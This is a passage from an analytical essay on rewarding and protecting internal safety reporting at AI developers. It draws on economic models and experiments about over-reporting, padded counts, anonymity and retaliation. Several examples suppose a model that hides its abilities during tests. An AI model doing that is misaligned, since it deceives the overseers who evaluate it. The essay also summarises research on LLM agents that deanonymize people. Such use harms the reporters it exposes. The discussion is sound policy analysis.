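- Nobody can reconstruct later what the bank knew at the time, so a court can't check whether its judgment was reasonable.

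Suppose a bank has checked a transaction and found nothing suspicious. There is still a small chance that it is laundering. The bank will report it anyway if

chance of laundering × chance that investigators uncover it × fine > cost of filing

If the two chances are 1% and 20% and filing costs $100, the bank starts reporting transactions that don't look suspicious once the fine passes $50,000. If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. Between these extremes, there may be a range of fines at which it monitors everything and reports only what looks suspicious.

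As the fine increases, successful prosecutions therefore rise at first and then fall back to their original level. A government that receives a report on every transaction knows no more about which ones to investigate than a government that receives none, and it is worse off overall because the banks have spent money on monitoring and filing. Takáts calls this pattern the information Laffer curve, after the Laffer curve, on which higher tax rates eventually bring in less revenue.

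Takáts's main remedy is to lower the fines. Another is a "safe harbour", a period in which banks that report well face no fines. The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more. A bank that stays silent is more likely to get caught, so the same fine puts more pressure on it to report. A company that responds to a scandal with both more investigations and harsher penalties for silence could likewise push its staff to report too much.

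The third remedy is a fee for each report. It gives the bank a reason to hold back weak reports, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole without losing that effect. Takáts shows that a fine can make the bank both monitor carefully and report selectively only if filing is expensive enough compared with monitoring. Suppose the bank's checks are right 90% of the time and 1% of transactions are laundering. Monitoring a transaction can then cost at most about 7.9 times as much as filing a report. If monitoring costs $50 and filing costs $10, some fine will work. If software halves the cost of filing to $5, the limit on monitoring drops to about $40, and no fine will work. A $5 fee would fix this by bringing the bank's cost of filing back to $10. Takáts warned that technology was likely to make reporting cheaper, and language models can now draft a report in seconds.

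Evidence from real banks is mixed. Takáts found US trends consistent with the model, and dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, concluded that Italian bankers were probably over-reporting between 2009 and 2012. They also concluded that missed cases had become rarer, though they inferred this from their own model. In *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, including more that were useful to investigators. They also found suggestive evidence that the banks had become better at screening. Inspections did not produce a flood of useless reports, perhaps because an inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

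Not all of Takáts's assumptions fit an AI developer. An engineer can attach logs and explain a concern over several pages, so whoever triages the report learns much more than that it exists. Directors who see only "14 new, 11 closed" are closer to the government's position in the model. Engineers are also more likely to fear punishment for speaking than for staying silent. The model probably fits managers better. If a company punished managers whenever a concern they had kept within the team later proved serious, their safest course would be to forward everything, including doubts they had already resolved.

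### From ten serious problems to three

The harm from extra reports depends on how many the triage team can handle. Suppose staff file 40 reports a quarter, 10 of which describe a serious problem, and the team can fully review 100. It reviews all 40 and finds all 10 serious problems. The company then starts giving staff credit for each report, and they file 400, of which 12 are serious. The team still has time for only 100 and picks them at random, so each report has a one in four chance of a review. On average, the team finds three of the 12 serious problems.

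The number of reports has risen tenfold, and even the number of serious reports has risen by a fifth, but the company finds 70% fewer serious problems than before. If the unread reports stay in the queue, the backlog grows by 300 reports every quarter.

Random selection is a pessimistic assumption, because a sensible officer would at least read the titles. Suppose a quick first sort discards 80% of the 388 minor reports and keeps all the serious ones. About 78 minor reports and 12 serious ones remain. Triage can review all 90, and it finds two more serious problems than it did before the company offered credit. The result changes a lot if the sort is a little worse:

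| | Reports left after the sort | Serious problems found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Before credit, no sort | 40 | 10 |
| Credit, no sort | 400 | 3 |
| Sort discards 80% of minor reports and no serious ones | 90 | 12 |
| Sort discards 50% of minor reports and no serious ones | 206 | 5.8 |
| Sort discards 80% of minor reports and 3 of the 12 serious ones | 87 | 9 |

Without a first sort, triage finds all S serious problems if it can review every report, and S × K/N if it can't, where S is the number of serious reports, N is the total number of reports and K is the number that triage can review. The company found 10 serious problems before it offered credit, and its triage can review 100 reports, so the extra volume helps only if S × 100/N is more than 10, which means that more than 10% of reports must be serious. With 12 serious reports, the total could rise from 40 to 119 and the company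 would still find more serious problems than before. With 400 reports, at least 41 would have to be serious. A company whose triage is already overloaded faces a stricter condition, because extra reports help only if the serious share among them is higher than among the reports it already gets.

A first sort relaxes the condition, but to beat the original 10 in this example, it has to keep at least 11 of the 12 serious reports and discard more than about 72% of the minor ones. An AI model could probably do this cheaply, but checking whether the sort works is harder. In the last row of the table, the triage team has time for 13 more reviews. If it uses them on a random sample of the 313 or so discarded reports, there is an 88% chance that it finds none of the three serious ones. The sort may also get worse over time, another case of Goodhart's law, as staff learn which words get a report past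 it.

Overloading reviewers can also lead people to submit more. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model of academic publishing by Bergstrom and Gross in which more submissions strain reviewers, who then judge less accurately, and authors respond by submitting even more. Something similar could happen with safety reports if tired reviewers start giving credit for weak ones.

### Ways to game a count

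Staff who want a higher count have several easy ways to get one:

- **Splitting.** An engineer who learns that a safety test ran on the wrong version of a model files one report about the test, another about the version label and a third about the launch document that cites the result.
- **Duplicates.** Five teammates who saw the same fault each file it, or one person files it through two channels.
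- **Trivial items.** Staff report broken links and out-of-date documents as safety concerns.
- **Holding reports back.** Someone who has already reached this quarter's target saves the next report for the following quarter.
- **Machine-written reports.** An engineer asks an AI model to go through a month of test logs and write up everything odd.

Holding reports back is probably the most dangerous of these, because a launch can happen before the report is filed. Counting reports over a rolling twelve months would weaken the motive, since staff would have no new quarter to save a report for.

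Some of the other practices can be innocent. Triage staff can infer from five separate reports of one fault that it is easy to notice, and splitting a report makes sense if different teams have to fix the parts. Some machine-written reports will describe real problems that no person had spotted. A company that banned all these practices would lose information along with the padding.

Crediting only the first report of a problem removes the reward for duplicates but makes staff compete to report first. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) links this rule to rushed, low-quality reports in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. An engineer who stopped to investigate could lose the credit to a colleague who reported a guess.

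### What each remedy distorts

Weighting credit by severity would discourage trivial reports only if the weights were very unequal. If a trivial report takes five minutes and a serious one takes 30 hours of investigation, the serious one needs more than 360 times the credit to earn more per hour. With that much credit at stake, staff will argue that their reports are serious, and the people doing triage will spend time on those arguments instead of on the problems. Heavy weights also reward staff for delaying reports, because a flaw may look minor at the design stage, when it has not hurt anyone yet, and the same flaw would earn far more credit a week before launch.

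Crediting only confirmed reports can still leave staff with a reason to pad their counts. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) show in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* that if only valid reports earn money and invalid ones carry no penalty, reporters have no reason to check a report before filing it. An engineer who files 100 machine-written reports, each with a 2% chance of earning a $500 credit, can expect to earn $1,000 for an afternoon's work, and triage staff have to read all 100 to find about two valid ones. Staff can also still earn more by splitting one real problem into several reports, because each report would be valid.

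The rule also favours certainty over importance. An engineer might be 95% sure of a mistake in a document and 20% sure of a catastrophic flaw in a model. Reporting the document mistake is more likely to earn credit, although the company would much rather hear about the model. Whoever confirms the reports can also influence the count. A manager who wants a high count may confirm reports on little evidence, while one with a small bonus budget may demand more.

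Laszka and colleagues compare three ways to make reporters check their work: accepting reports only from people with a good enough record of accuracy, capping how many reports each person can file, and deducting money for invalid reports. In an invented example where all reporters are equally good at checking, the accuracy requirement improved the organisation's payoff by up to 70%, deductions by up to 69% and the cap by up to 55%. When they added a second group of reporters who were worse at checking, the accuracy requirement improved the payoff by up to 31%, deductions by up to 52% and the cap by up to 13%. Deductions did best in the mixed group because they let each person decide how much checking was worthwhile. These percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but the ranking in the mixed group is plausible for a company whose staff range from security experts to lawyers.

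Deductions have a serious drawback for safety concerns because they can discourage staff from reporting flaws they are unsure of. If the deduction for an unconfirmed report equals the credit for a confirmed one, reporters can expect to gain only when they are more than 50% sure. An engineer who is 20% sure of a catastrophic flaw would expect to lose credit by reporting it. A deduction of one ninth of the credit lowers the threshold to 10%, but even a small penalty could deter someone who already worries about retaliation.

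Other barriers to filing, such as deposits or demands for proof, also deter people with something useful to report. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, modelled such barriers for companies that leave their bounties unchanged. The barriers benefited the companies only when handling reports was expensive enough. In their main example, the number of expert searchers fell from about 26 to 9. Each remaining expert's chance of finding a given flaw at first rose from 1.7% to 2.3% because competition fell, so figures for results per person would have improved while the group as a whole covered less. The model understates the barriers' benefits because it leaves out the junk reports they are meant to stop. Oyama and colleagues prefer a filter that removes worthless reports directly, as long as it rarely rejects good ones.

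A cap on credit is less restrictive than a cap on reports, because staff can still file as many as they like. In the example with 400 reports, suppose the company has 100 staff and credits each for one report a quarter. If nobody filed without credit, triage would receive 100 reports, exactly as many as it can review. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) explains that authors who can submit only a few papers, and can't trade their submission slots, have a reason to send their best work, and nobody else has to judge its quality first. The 100 reports might be better for the same reason, but only if engineers can tell which of their concerns is the most serious.

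Caps bring back some of the other tricks, however. An engineer who has used up this quarter's credit may hold the next report back or let a colleague file it. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that strict limits at machine learning conferences might similarly change whose name appears on a paper without stopping anyone from submitting it. People can also put more into each submission. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a model of applicants who use AI, a limit on the number of submissions makes each one denser, so the total work can still exceed the reviewers' capacity. A safety team could similarly receive one report containing 30 concerns and have to search it for the serious one.

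The last common remedy is to count how many reported problems the company fixes. This is closer to what the company wants, and padding is less useful if it leads to no repair. But reporters rarely control when a problem gets fixed, so staff would learn to report problems that are easy to fix. An engineer who reports a deep flaw in how a model was trained might wait a year for credit, while a colleague who reports a wrong setting gets it the same afternoon.

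The people who close reports would also be under pressure. They could count a problem as resolved after adding a warning to a document or labelling it an "accepted risk". An independent reviewer could reopen a random sample of closed reports to check whether the problems were fixed. That would make false closures riskier, but it would not make anyone more willing to take on a problem that needs six months of work and counts as only one resolution.

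## Models of confidentiality and high stakes

In the models so far, filing a report costs an engineer some time or, at worst, part of a bonus. A report that delays a launch could also cost the engineer a job. A simple rule covers both kinds of cost. A person reports if

qB + r > pL + c

q is the chance that the report changes a decision, and B is the value in dollars that the person puts on that change. r is the credit for a counted report (a sum of money here, unlike the r in C = P × n × r). p is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the reporter, L is what the reporter would then lose, and c is the effort of reporting.

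### A $200 credit and a $40,000 risk

Suppose an engineer notices an out-of-date instruction in a safety document. Reporting it is worth $50 to the engineer, takes $100 of effort and carries no risk of punishment, so the engineer doesn't bother. If the company pays $200 for each report, the engineer's benefit rises to $250, which exceeds the effort, and the engineer files.

The same engineer then suspects that a model about to launch hides some of its abilities during tests. The engineer values changing the launch decision at $300,000, and a report has a 10% chance of changing it, so qB is $30,000. Writing the report takes $1,000 of effort. The engineer puts the chance of being identified and punished at 2% and could lose $2 million in pay and shares, an expected loss of $40,000. Reporting would be worthwhile only if qB plus the credit exceeded $41,000, but the $200 credit raises the total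 to only $30,200.

To change this decision with credit alone, the company would have to pay more than $11,000 a report, which would attract a great deal of padding. It could get the same result by reducing p from 2% to 1.4% or raising q from 10% to 14%. To this engineer, $200 is worth as much as a 0.01 percentage point fall in p.

Few people calculate like this, and many would fear a small chance of ruin more than the average loss implies. Others would report despite almost any personal risk, because their conscience makes B very large. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found apparent moral motives in at least 26 of 30 whistleblowing cases from various industries, and financial motives in eight. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 43–57% suffered harm to their careers. These percentages don't estimate p for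 an ordinary internal report, because the sample came from lists of famous whistleblowers, most of whom eventually went outside their organisations. Beri and Baker argue that AI staff have especially much to lose, since they may be giving up very high pay in a small industry where people know each other.

The rule treats q and p as separate, but they may be linked. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models reporting in the British health service and assumes that reporters are punished only if management rejects their report. A higher q then makes success more likely and punishment less likely.

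In Ercole's model, q depends heavily on colleagues. Suppose the engineer reports that a safety test ran on the wrong version of a model. Teammates who privately agree may have signed off on that test, so backing the report would invite questions about their own work. Protecting the engineer's job doesn't change this, so it can raise the number of reports without raising the share that management upholds. A board that saw only the count would then think the channel had improved more than it had. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, which seems to suit teams where several people have approved the same work.

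An engineer's decision to report depends on the risk they perceive, so talking about protection can discourage reports. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research for policymakers, warns that explicit promises of protection in a hotline policy can make people more aware of the dangers.

### Credit needs a name

Anonymity is the obvious way to lower p, but a company can't credit an anonymous report to the person who filed it. Suppose anonymity cuts p from 2% to 0.5%. The table shows the left side of the rule minus the right side, so the engineer files if the figure is positive.

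| | Named, no credit | Named, $200 credit | Anonymous, no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date instruction | −$50 | $150 | −$50 |
| Model that may hide its abilities | −$11,000 | −$10,800 | $19,000 |

The engineer signs the trivial report and collects $200, but files the important one, about the model, anonymously and without payment. A ranking of staff by credited reports would count only the trivial report. If staff distrusted the anonymous channel, the company would never hear about the model.

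Confidential reports are a partial compromise, because the officer who handles them knows the reporter's name and could arrange a payment. But bonuses and performance reviews usually involve the reporter's manager, who may be responsible for the problem. Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office let AI staff report anonymously through a lawyer. This makes sense when the reward is a percentage of a large fine, but a $200 reward isn't worth hiring a lawyer for.

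Anonymity can also lower q, because investigators may find it harder to ask follow-up questions. In the example, the engineer would still report the model anonymously if q stayed above about 3.7%. IZA World of Labor notes that banning anonymous reports should deter false ones, but a ban would also deter people with a serious concern and a lot to lose.

Even an anonymous report carries some risk, and AI has probably increased it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of its guesses were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to find than most people who hide their names, and a forum history has far more text than one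 safety report. But the agent had to search the open web, while an employer might have only a dozen suspects and years of their messages.

Writing style is one clue to who wrote a report. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that guided rewriting made it harder to identify who had written a news article, while preserving the article's meaning. An engineer could try rewriting a report this way, preferably without using a company system that keeps logs. But rewriting can't hide the facts, and if a report describes an experiment only three people have seen, the search narrows to those three.

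The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how a company could do such a search. According to the article, one person familiar with the matter told The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news stories about internal matters to a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and documents, which suggests possible sources by checking who had access to the published information. This account concerns leaks to the press, not internal safety reports, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. But an engineer who has read it may doubt that any report is anonymous, including those made through OpenAI's hotline, whose anonymous users the company says it can't identify.

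### One report from a team of twelve

Team-level credit only partly avoids the conflict. A company can reward a team without knowing which member filed a report, but somebody still has to know which team it came from. In a company of 600 people, crediting a team of twelve narrows the possible sources of an anonymous report from 600 to twelve. Team credit also gives teammates a reason to welcome a report instead of resenting it, but the incentive is weak, because $200 shared among twelve people is less than $17 each.

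Publishing the team's count has the same effect. Suppose it rises from zero to one after a quarter in which an engineer objected to a test in a meeting. The manager thinks this engineer is eight times as likely to have filed the report as each of the other eleven members. The chance that the engineer filed it is then 8/19, or 42%, which may be enough for a vindictive manager to retaliate. If the manager is wrong, the retaliation falls on someone who never reported anything, and the rest of the team learns that they could be punished even if they don't report.

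Readers can sometimes work out a small number that a company has hidden. If the company leaves one team's figure blank but publishes a total of 14, and the other teams' figures add up to 13, the missing figure is 1. Frequent updates create a similar problem, because a reader can subtract last month's running total from this month's and see when a report arrived. It is safer to publish only company-wide figures covering a year or more, and to delay any credit to teams until well after the event.

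Some British rules protect workers from being identified when their concerns are reported or shared. *Prescribed persons* (2023), a section of the Employment Rights Act on annual reports about whistleblowing to bodies such as regulators, bars regulations from requiring details that would identify a worker. In the health service, the guidance *Freedom to speak up* tells the guardians who hear staff concerns to use only anonymous data when they share cases with other guardians. If a department is so small that someone could still recognise the person, the guardian needs that person's consent.

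Another approach is to have all employees do the same visible thing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a system in which employees visit a secure building run by an outside verifier and can report violations there. It suggests making all visits the same length so that nobody stands out by staying longer, but notes that sending everyone may be impractical for companies with around 100,000 staff. A simpler version would be a short monthly safety form that every employee must submit, even if most write only "nothing to report". The company would have to count only the forms that contain a concern, since the total would just reflect the number of employees.

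### When the response gives the reporter away

A manager can also learn about a report from what the company does next. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. At an AI developer, these could be the compliance team, a manager and an engineer. Compliance can't verify the engineer's message, and the manager can threaten to retaliate if compliance intervenes.

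Suppose the compliance team investigates every report and nothing else. The manager then knows that any investigation means the engineer reported, and can threaten to end the engineer's career if one begins. If the threat works, the engineer doesn't report, no investigation begins, and the manager never has to carry out the threat. The company counts zero reports, which looks reassuring.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too strongly to reports stops communication. Some randomness in the response prevents this. Suppose ten of 100 teams have a report, and compliance investigates 80% of teams with a report and 20% of teams without one. It then investigates eight teams with a report and 18 without one, so only eight of the 26 investigations, or 31%, follow a report.

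Randomness weakens the threat in two ways. If the manager promises to punish the engineer after any investigation, reporting now raises the chance of punishment by 60 percentage points instead of 100. The manager must also punish some engineers who stayed silent, or the threat will lose its force. That is expensive if good engineers are hard to replace. (Researchers have tested a related idea with garbled surveys, which randomly alter some of the answers.)

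Ignoring a fifth of reports would be reckless if one of them might concern a catastrophe. An AI developer would do better to investigate every report and add routine inspections of 20% of the other teams. In the example, ten of 28 investigations, or 36%, would then follow a report, so reporters would keep most of their protection. The inspections would also provide an independent check on how many problems exist.

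This makes counts harder to compare over time. If a company announces that it will act on every report, its count might fall because managers have started making threats, and might rise again if the company adds random inspections. Neither change would be much evidence about safety. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that unverifiable reports can still help to evaluate a policy, if the evaluation accounts for how the policy affects what people report. Their model fits misconduct best, because when a whole team has made an honest mistake about an AI model, there may be nobody with a reason to threaten anyone.

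Pooling accusations can also make them less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2020) find in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* that when an authority pools accusations and the punishment is severe, the accusations can become almost uninformative, while offences remain frequent. Suppose a company dismisses managers only after several people have complained. A manager who fears dismissal has a reason to avoid wronging a second person. The victim of a real offence then expects no one else to come forward, and may decide that a lone accusation is not worth the risk of retaliation. A rule that several reports automatically stop a launch or end a career could therefore make the number of reports less informative.

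### Pay that rewards silence

A company can also discourage reports by paying people in a way that makes silence profitable. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2004) models a chief executive who gains from exaggerating short-term earnings. The firm has two divisions, each of which adds 1 to earnings if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each division manager sees only their own result. If only one division succeeds, true earnings are 1, but the chief executive wants to announce 2. The manager of the failed division can prove this is false and can demand money to keep quiet.

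Managers receive the hush money only when their division fails, so it narrows the gap between their pay for success and their pay for failure, and they make less effort. In Friebel and Guriev's numerical example, each division's chance of success is 50% if the chief executive has only long-term incentives and reports honestly, but 31% if short-term incentives lead to exaggeration. The hush money explains little of this drop, since setting it to zero in their equation raises the chance only to 33%. Most of the drop happens because a chief executive who plans to exaggerate has less reason to pay managers for real success.

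The chief executive can avoid the bargaining by offering performance pay in advance. If part of each division manager's bonus depends on the short-term share price, a manager who exposed the false figure would lose money. Promotions can also keep managers quiet, as can lax supervision, because a manager who has broken the rules too can't easily accuse anyone else. Friebel and Guriev's *Whistle‐Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012) presents the weaker effort as a harmful effect of potential whistleblowing itself, although in the model it arises because the chief executive has something to hide.

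Many engineers at AI developers also own shares. Suppose the engineer with suspicions about the model owns $1 million in company stock and expects a delayed launch to cut the share price by 5%. A successful report would cost the engineer $50,000. Anonymity doesn't prevent this loss, because the shares fall whoever filed the report. With a 10% chance of success, the expected loss is $5,000, which would reduce the engineer's net gain from an anonymous report in the earlier table from $19,000 to $14,000.

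Shares that staff can't sell for several years should discourage reports less, and might even encourage them, if a hidden flaw is likely to come out and hurt the price in that time. Hush money is less likely at an AI developer than in the model. The model's division manager can prove that the earnings are false, whereas an engineer often has only a suspicion about an AI system, and executives may find it easier to dismiss a suspicion than to pay for silence.

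### How many false alarms are worth it

L is the reporter's personal stake. Harm stakes, the damage if a concern is right and everyone ignores it, are a separate matter and can justify reading many reports that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a full review costs k, and missing a serious problem costs M. If a fraction s of reports are serious and a review always catches a serious problem, reviewing one more report saves sM on average. It is worth doing if sM > k, so the break-even serious share is

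s = k / M

If a review costs $2,000 and missing a serious problem costs $20,000, reviewing every report is worth the cost only if at least 10% are serious. If a miss costs $10 million, the share needed falls to one in 5,000, or one in 2,500 if reviews catch only half of the serious problems. At that cost per miss, reviewing would be well worth it in the earlier example, where 12 of 400 reports were serious. Reviewing all 400 would cost $800,000 and, if it caught all 12 problems, avoid $120 million of harm.

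The cost of a review, k, includes any launch delay as well as the reviewer's time. If each review delays a launch by a day, and a day's delay costs $1 million, k rises to $1,002,000 and the break-even share rises to about 10%. A company that wants to hear weak concerns should therefore make the first review quick and stop work only once there is more evidence.

The formula also assumes that the triage team has time for another review. If it doesn't, reviewing one report means leaving another unread, however large M is. High stakes are then a reason to hire more reviewers. If 3% of the unread reports are serious and a miss costs $10 million, each extra review is worth $300,000. But even at that price, a company may not find people who understand both the model and the risk.

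The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, according to Beri and Baker. They also cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per employee each year. Awards are an imperfect measure of how many tips are serious, since a tip can be useful without earning one. If 47 of the 24,980 tips were serious and each review cost $2,000, reviewing every tip would pay for itself only if each serious tip were worth more than about $1.06 million.

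Beri and Baker argue that unhelpful tips do little damage to compliance as long as they rarely lead to penalties. They acknowledge criticism that the Commission has too few people to sift through tips, and recommend more staff and money for an AI whistleblower office.

The manager who decides which reports to review may have a very different break-even share from the company's. In Ercole's model, management weighs the cost of an investigation against the benefit of confirming a genuine report, the liability if a rejected report later comes to light, and the future harm that action would prevent. Managers who expect to leave soon give little weight to the liability and the future harm. Suppose a manager would lose $50,000 in bonus if a miss came to light while they were still in the job, and the chance of that is 10%. The manager's expected loss from a miss is then $5,000. If a review takes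 $2,000 from the manager's budget, the manager's break-even share is 40%, while the company's is one in 5,000.

Turnover makes this worse. Ercole points out that a new manager inherits a record of outcomes without the reasoning behind them. A file full of reports marked "unsubstantiated" makes the next report look less credible, even if the earlier reviews were inconclusive. Recording why a reviewer closed each report, and how sure they were, would help the next manager judge it fairly.

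### Concerns that few people can check

AI developers have good reasons to restrict access to model weights, training methods and unreleased results, which competitors or foreign governments might steal. But some problems can be noticed only by someone who knows two separate facts, such as what went into a model's training data and how the model scored on a test. Suppose a company has 600 staff, and 60 of them can see each fact, with the two groups chosen independently. On average, six people can see both. If the company cuts each group to 12, there is about a 78% chance that nobody can see both.

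Friebel and Guriev similarly argue that in a flat hierarchy, each unit knows only a small part of the firm's results, so no single unit may have enough information to challenge a false total. They add that spy networks and criminal gangs tell members only about their own unit, partly because a member who knows little has less to gain by informing. An AI developer that restricts information to stop theft can unintentionally weaken internal reporting in the same way.

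Secrecy also affects the engineer who does notice a problem. It lowers q if the compliance officer isn't allowed to see the evidence, or if the only colleagues who could confirm it are the ones whose work is in question. It raises p because an access log may list only a few people who could have written the report. Anthropic's commitment to share complete risk reports with at least 200 employees should help with both, to the extent that the problem is visible in those reports. For more sensitive projects, a company could give a few reviewers from outside the team standing access to all the evidence. If they looked at it routinely, their opening a file would not reveal that someone had complained.

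## Experiments on rewarding and protecting people who report

Judging by the models, a small credit mainly attracts trivial reports, while better protection attracts important ones. No AI developer has published an experiment on this, but economists have tested rewards and protection on students and garment workers, and hospitals have paid trainee doctors to file incident reports. The laboratory experiments have an advantage over any company's records because the experimenters know exactly how many problems there were.

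### A $5 reward for reporting a manager

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, divided 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, into "firms" and a "public". Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first worked through joint tasks meant to build loyalty. The employees then earned money by solving sums, part of which went into a fund they shared with the manager. The manager could double the fund honestly, by solving harder sums, or by breaking the law, which cost each of six members of the public $1. Employees gained from the crime too, and reporting it cost an employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

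The experimenters offered some employees $5 for reporting, which turned the $2.50 loss into a $2.50 gain. They told some employees that members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face. They also varied whether members of the public knew that the lawbreaking cost them money. The table shows the share of employees who chose to report.

| | No reward | $5 reward |
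|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of the harm, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings and made no difference in the fourth. Butler and colleagues had predicted that money would weaken the effect of public approval, because people would see a paid whistleblower as a snitch. Instead, when the public knew about the harm, the reward raised reporting only if the public could also show approval. They suggest money may have displaced a moral motive in the setting where it failed, but they call this speculation because they didn't design the experiment to test it. The groups were small, and the 21% in the table is five employees out of 24.

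Each employee decided in advance whether to report if the manager broke the law. This gave a very clean measure of willingness to report, but it also ruled out false or trivial reports, so the experiment can't show whether rewards encourage them. Managers couldn't retaliate either. Only about 8% of them broke the law, too few to establish whether rewards deter wrongdoing.

Other experiments disagree about how easily rewards weaken people's moral motivation to report. Feldman and Lobel (2010) gave survey respondents written scenarios and concluded that a reward would reduce reporting in some cases. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which financial incentives could also discourage reports in certain contexts. But Butler and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Schmolke and Utikal (2016) in which even modest rewards made people more likely to report. One weakness of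 survey scenarios is that respondents can claim high principles without losing anything, whereas participants in the experiment by Butler and colleagues lost real money by acting on theirs.

Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested a "prosocial" reward, which benefits others instead of the person who reports. It made whistleblowing more likely than no reward did, and it motivated people no less than cash. They found weak evidence that it worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral. This kind of reward would be practical for an AI developer because the company could donate to charity for an anonymous report without knowing who filed it. But the company would still be rewarding the number of reports, so staff who cared about the charity would have a reason to file more.

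### Protection, false reports and tired prosecutors

Protection can work like a reward for someone who is about to lose their job. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied this with 648 participants, nearly all students, at the University of Hamburg. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four. An employer could break a rule for profit, which harmed a third party. An employee saw what the employer did and could report it, truthfully or not. A prosecutor, who saw only whether the employee had reported, then decided whether to investigate. Any investigation revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

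Half of the employees were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, so employers wanted to dismiss them whether or not they reported anything. The main comparison, with 240 participants, was between a version of the game in which employers could dismiss anyone and one in which they could not dismiss an employee who had filed a report.

| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
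| Less productive employees who reported real rule-breaking | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real rule-breaking | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Rule-breaking that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

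With protection, employees reported far more of the real rule-breaking, as its supporters hope. But they also filed many more unfounded reports, and prosecutors responded to fewer of the reports they received. Employers did not break the rule significantly less often.

Suppose 100 employers break the rule and 100 don't, and the two kinds of employee are split evenly between them. At the rates in the table, protection would raise the number of reports from about 89 to 153, an increase of 72%, but the number of true reports that prosecutors investigate would fall from about 65 to 60.

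Protection gave the prosecutors good reason to be more selective. Compared with doing nothing, investigating a report gained them 10 points if the employer had broken the rule and lost them 20 if not, so it raised their expected score only when more than two thirds of reports were true. In the experiment, 71% of reports were true without protection and 58% with it. A prosecutor who cared only about points would have ignored every report in the protected version.

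False reports don't fully explain why prosecutors investigated less often when employees were protected, however. Mechtenberg and colleagues ran two more versions in which a report protected the employee only if the prosecutor investigated it. In one of these, the investigation also had to confirm that the employer had broken the rule. This extra condition cut unfounded reports from 72% to 19% among less productive employees and from 27% to 5% among the others, with little change in truthful reporting. The share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both versions, compared with 93% in the game without protection, where reports were slightly less reliable.

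Perhaps prosecutors give too little weight to a report once they know that its author could gain from filing it. In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier draft, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) wrote that fraudulent claims weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. They are more cautious in the final version, and the extra treatments justify this.

Protecting only people who turned out to be right removed most of the false reports without discouraging true ones. But employees in the game always knew whether the employer had broken the rule. An engineer who is 20% sure that a model hides its abilities would have an 80% chance of going unprotected. Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the policy, because whistleblowers in real cases can wait years for a court to establish the facts.

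The main pattern held when the experimenters made less productive employees as valuable as their replacements, which removed the obvious reason to dismiss them. Protection then raised reports of real rule-breaking from about half to well over 90%. Unfounded reports rose from about 5% to 61% among less productive employees and 48% among the others, and prosecutors again investigated 65% of reports instead of 94%. This time protection deterred some rule-breaking, as employers with less productive employees broke the rule 32% of the time instead of 50%.

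### Hospitals that paid trainee doctors

Hospitals have come closest to testing a reward for the report count itself. Residents, who are doctors training in a speciality, see much of what goes wrong on a ward but traditionally file few incident reports. Starting in the 2014–15 academic year, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina offered its trainees a $200 bonus for reaching a target of two reports per trainee per year. Each training programme had to reach the target as a group, so a trainee's bonus also depended on how many reports colleagues filed.

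According to *Financial incentive boosts patient safety reporting by medical trainees* in Becker's Hospital Review, trainees filed 74 of the hospital's 16,498 safety reports in the year before the bonus and 1,288, or 7% of the total, in its first year. That is about 17 times as many, but still little more than one report each for roughly 1,000 trainees.

Rumack (2018), in *Incentives Can Drive Change in Residents' Patient Care*, noted that the rise in reporting lasted for three years and saw it as strong support for using incentives. This seems to give the bonus too much credit, because Duke's figures compare trainees before and after the bonus, and the hospital added training at the same time. The bonus also stayed in place for those three years, so the figures can't show whether trainees would have kept reporting if the hospital had stopped paying the $200.

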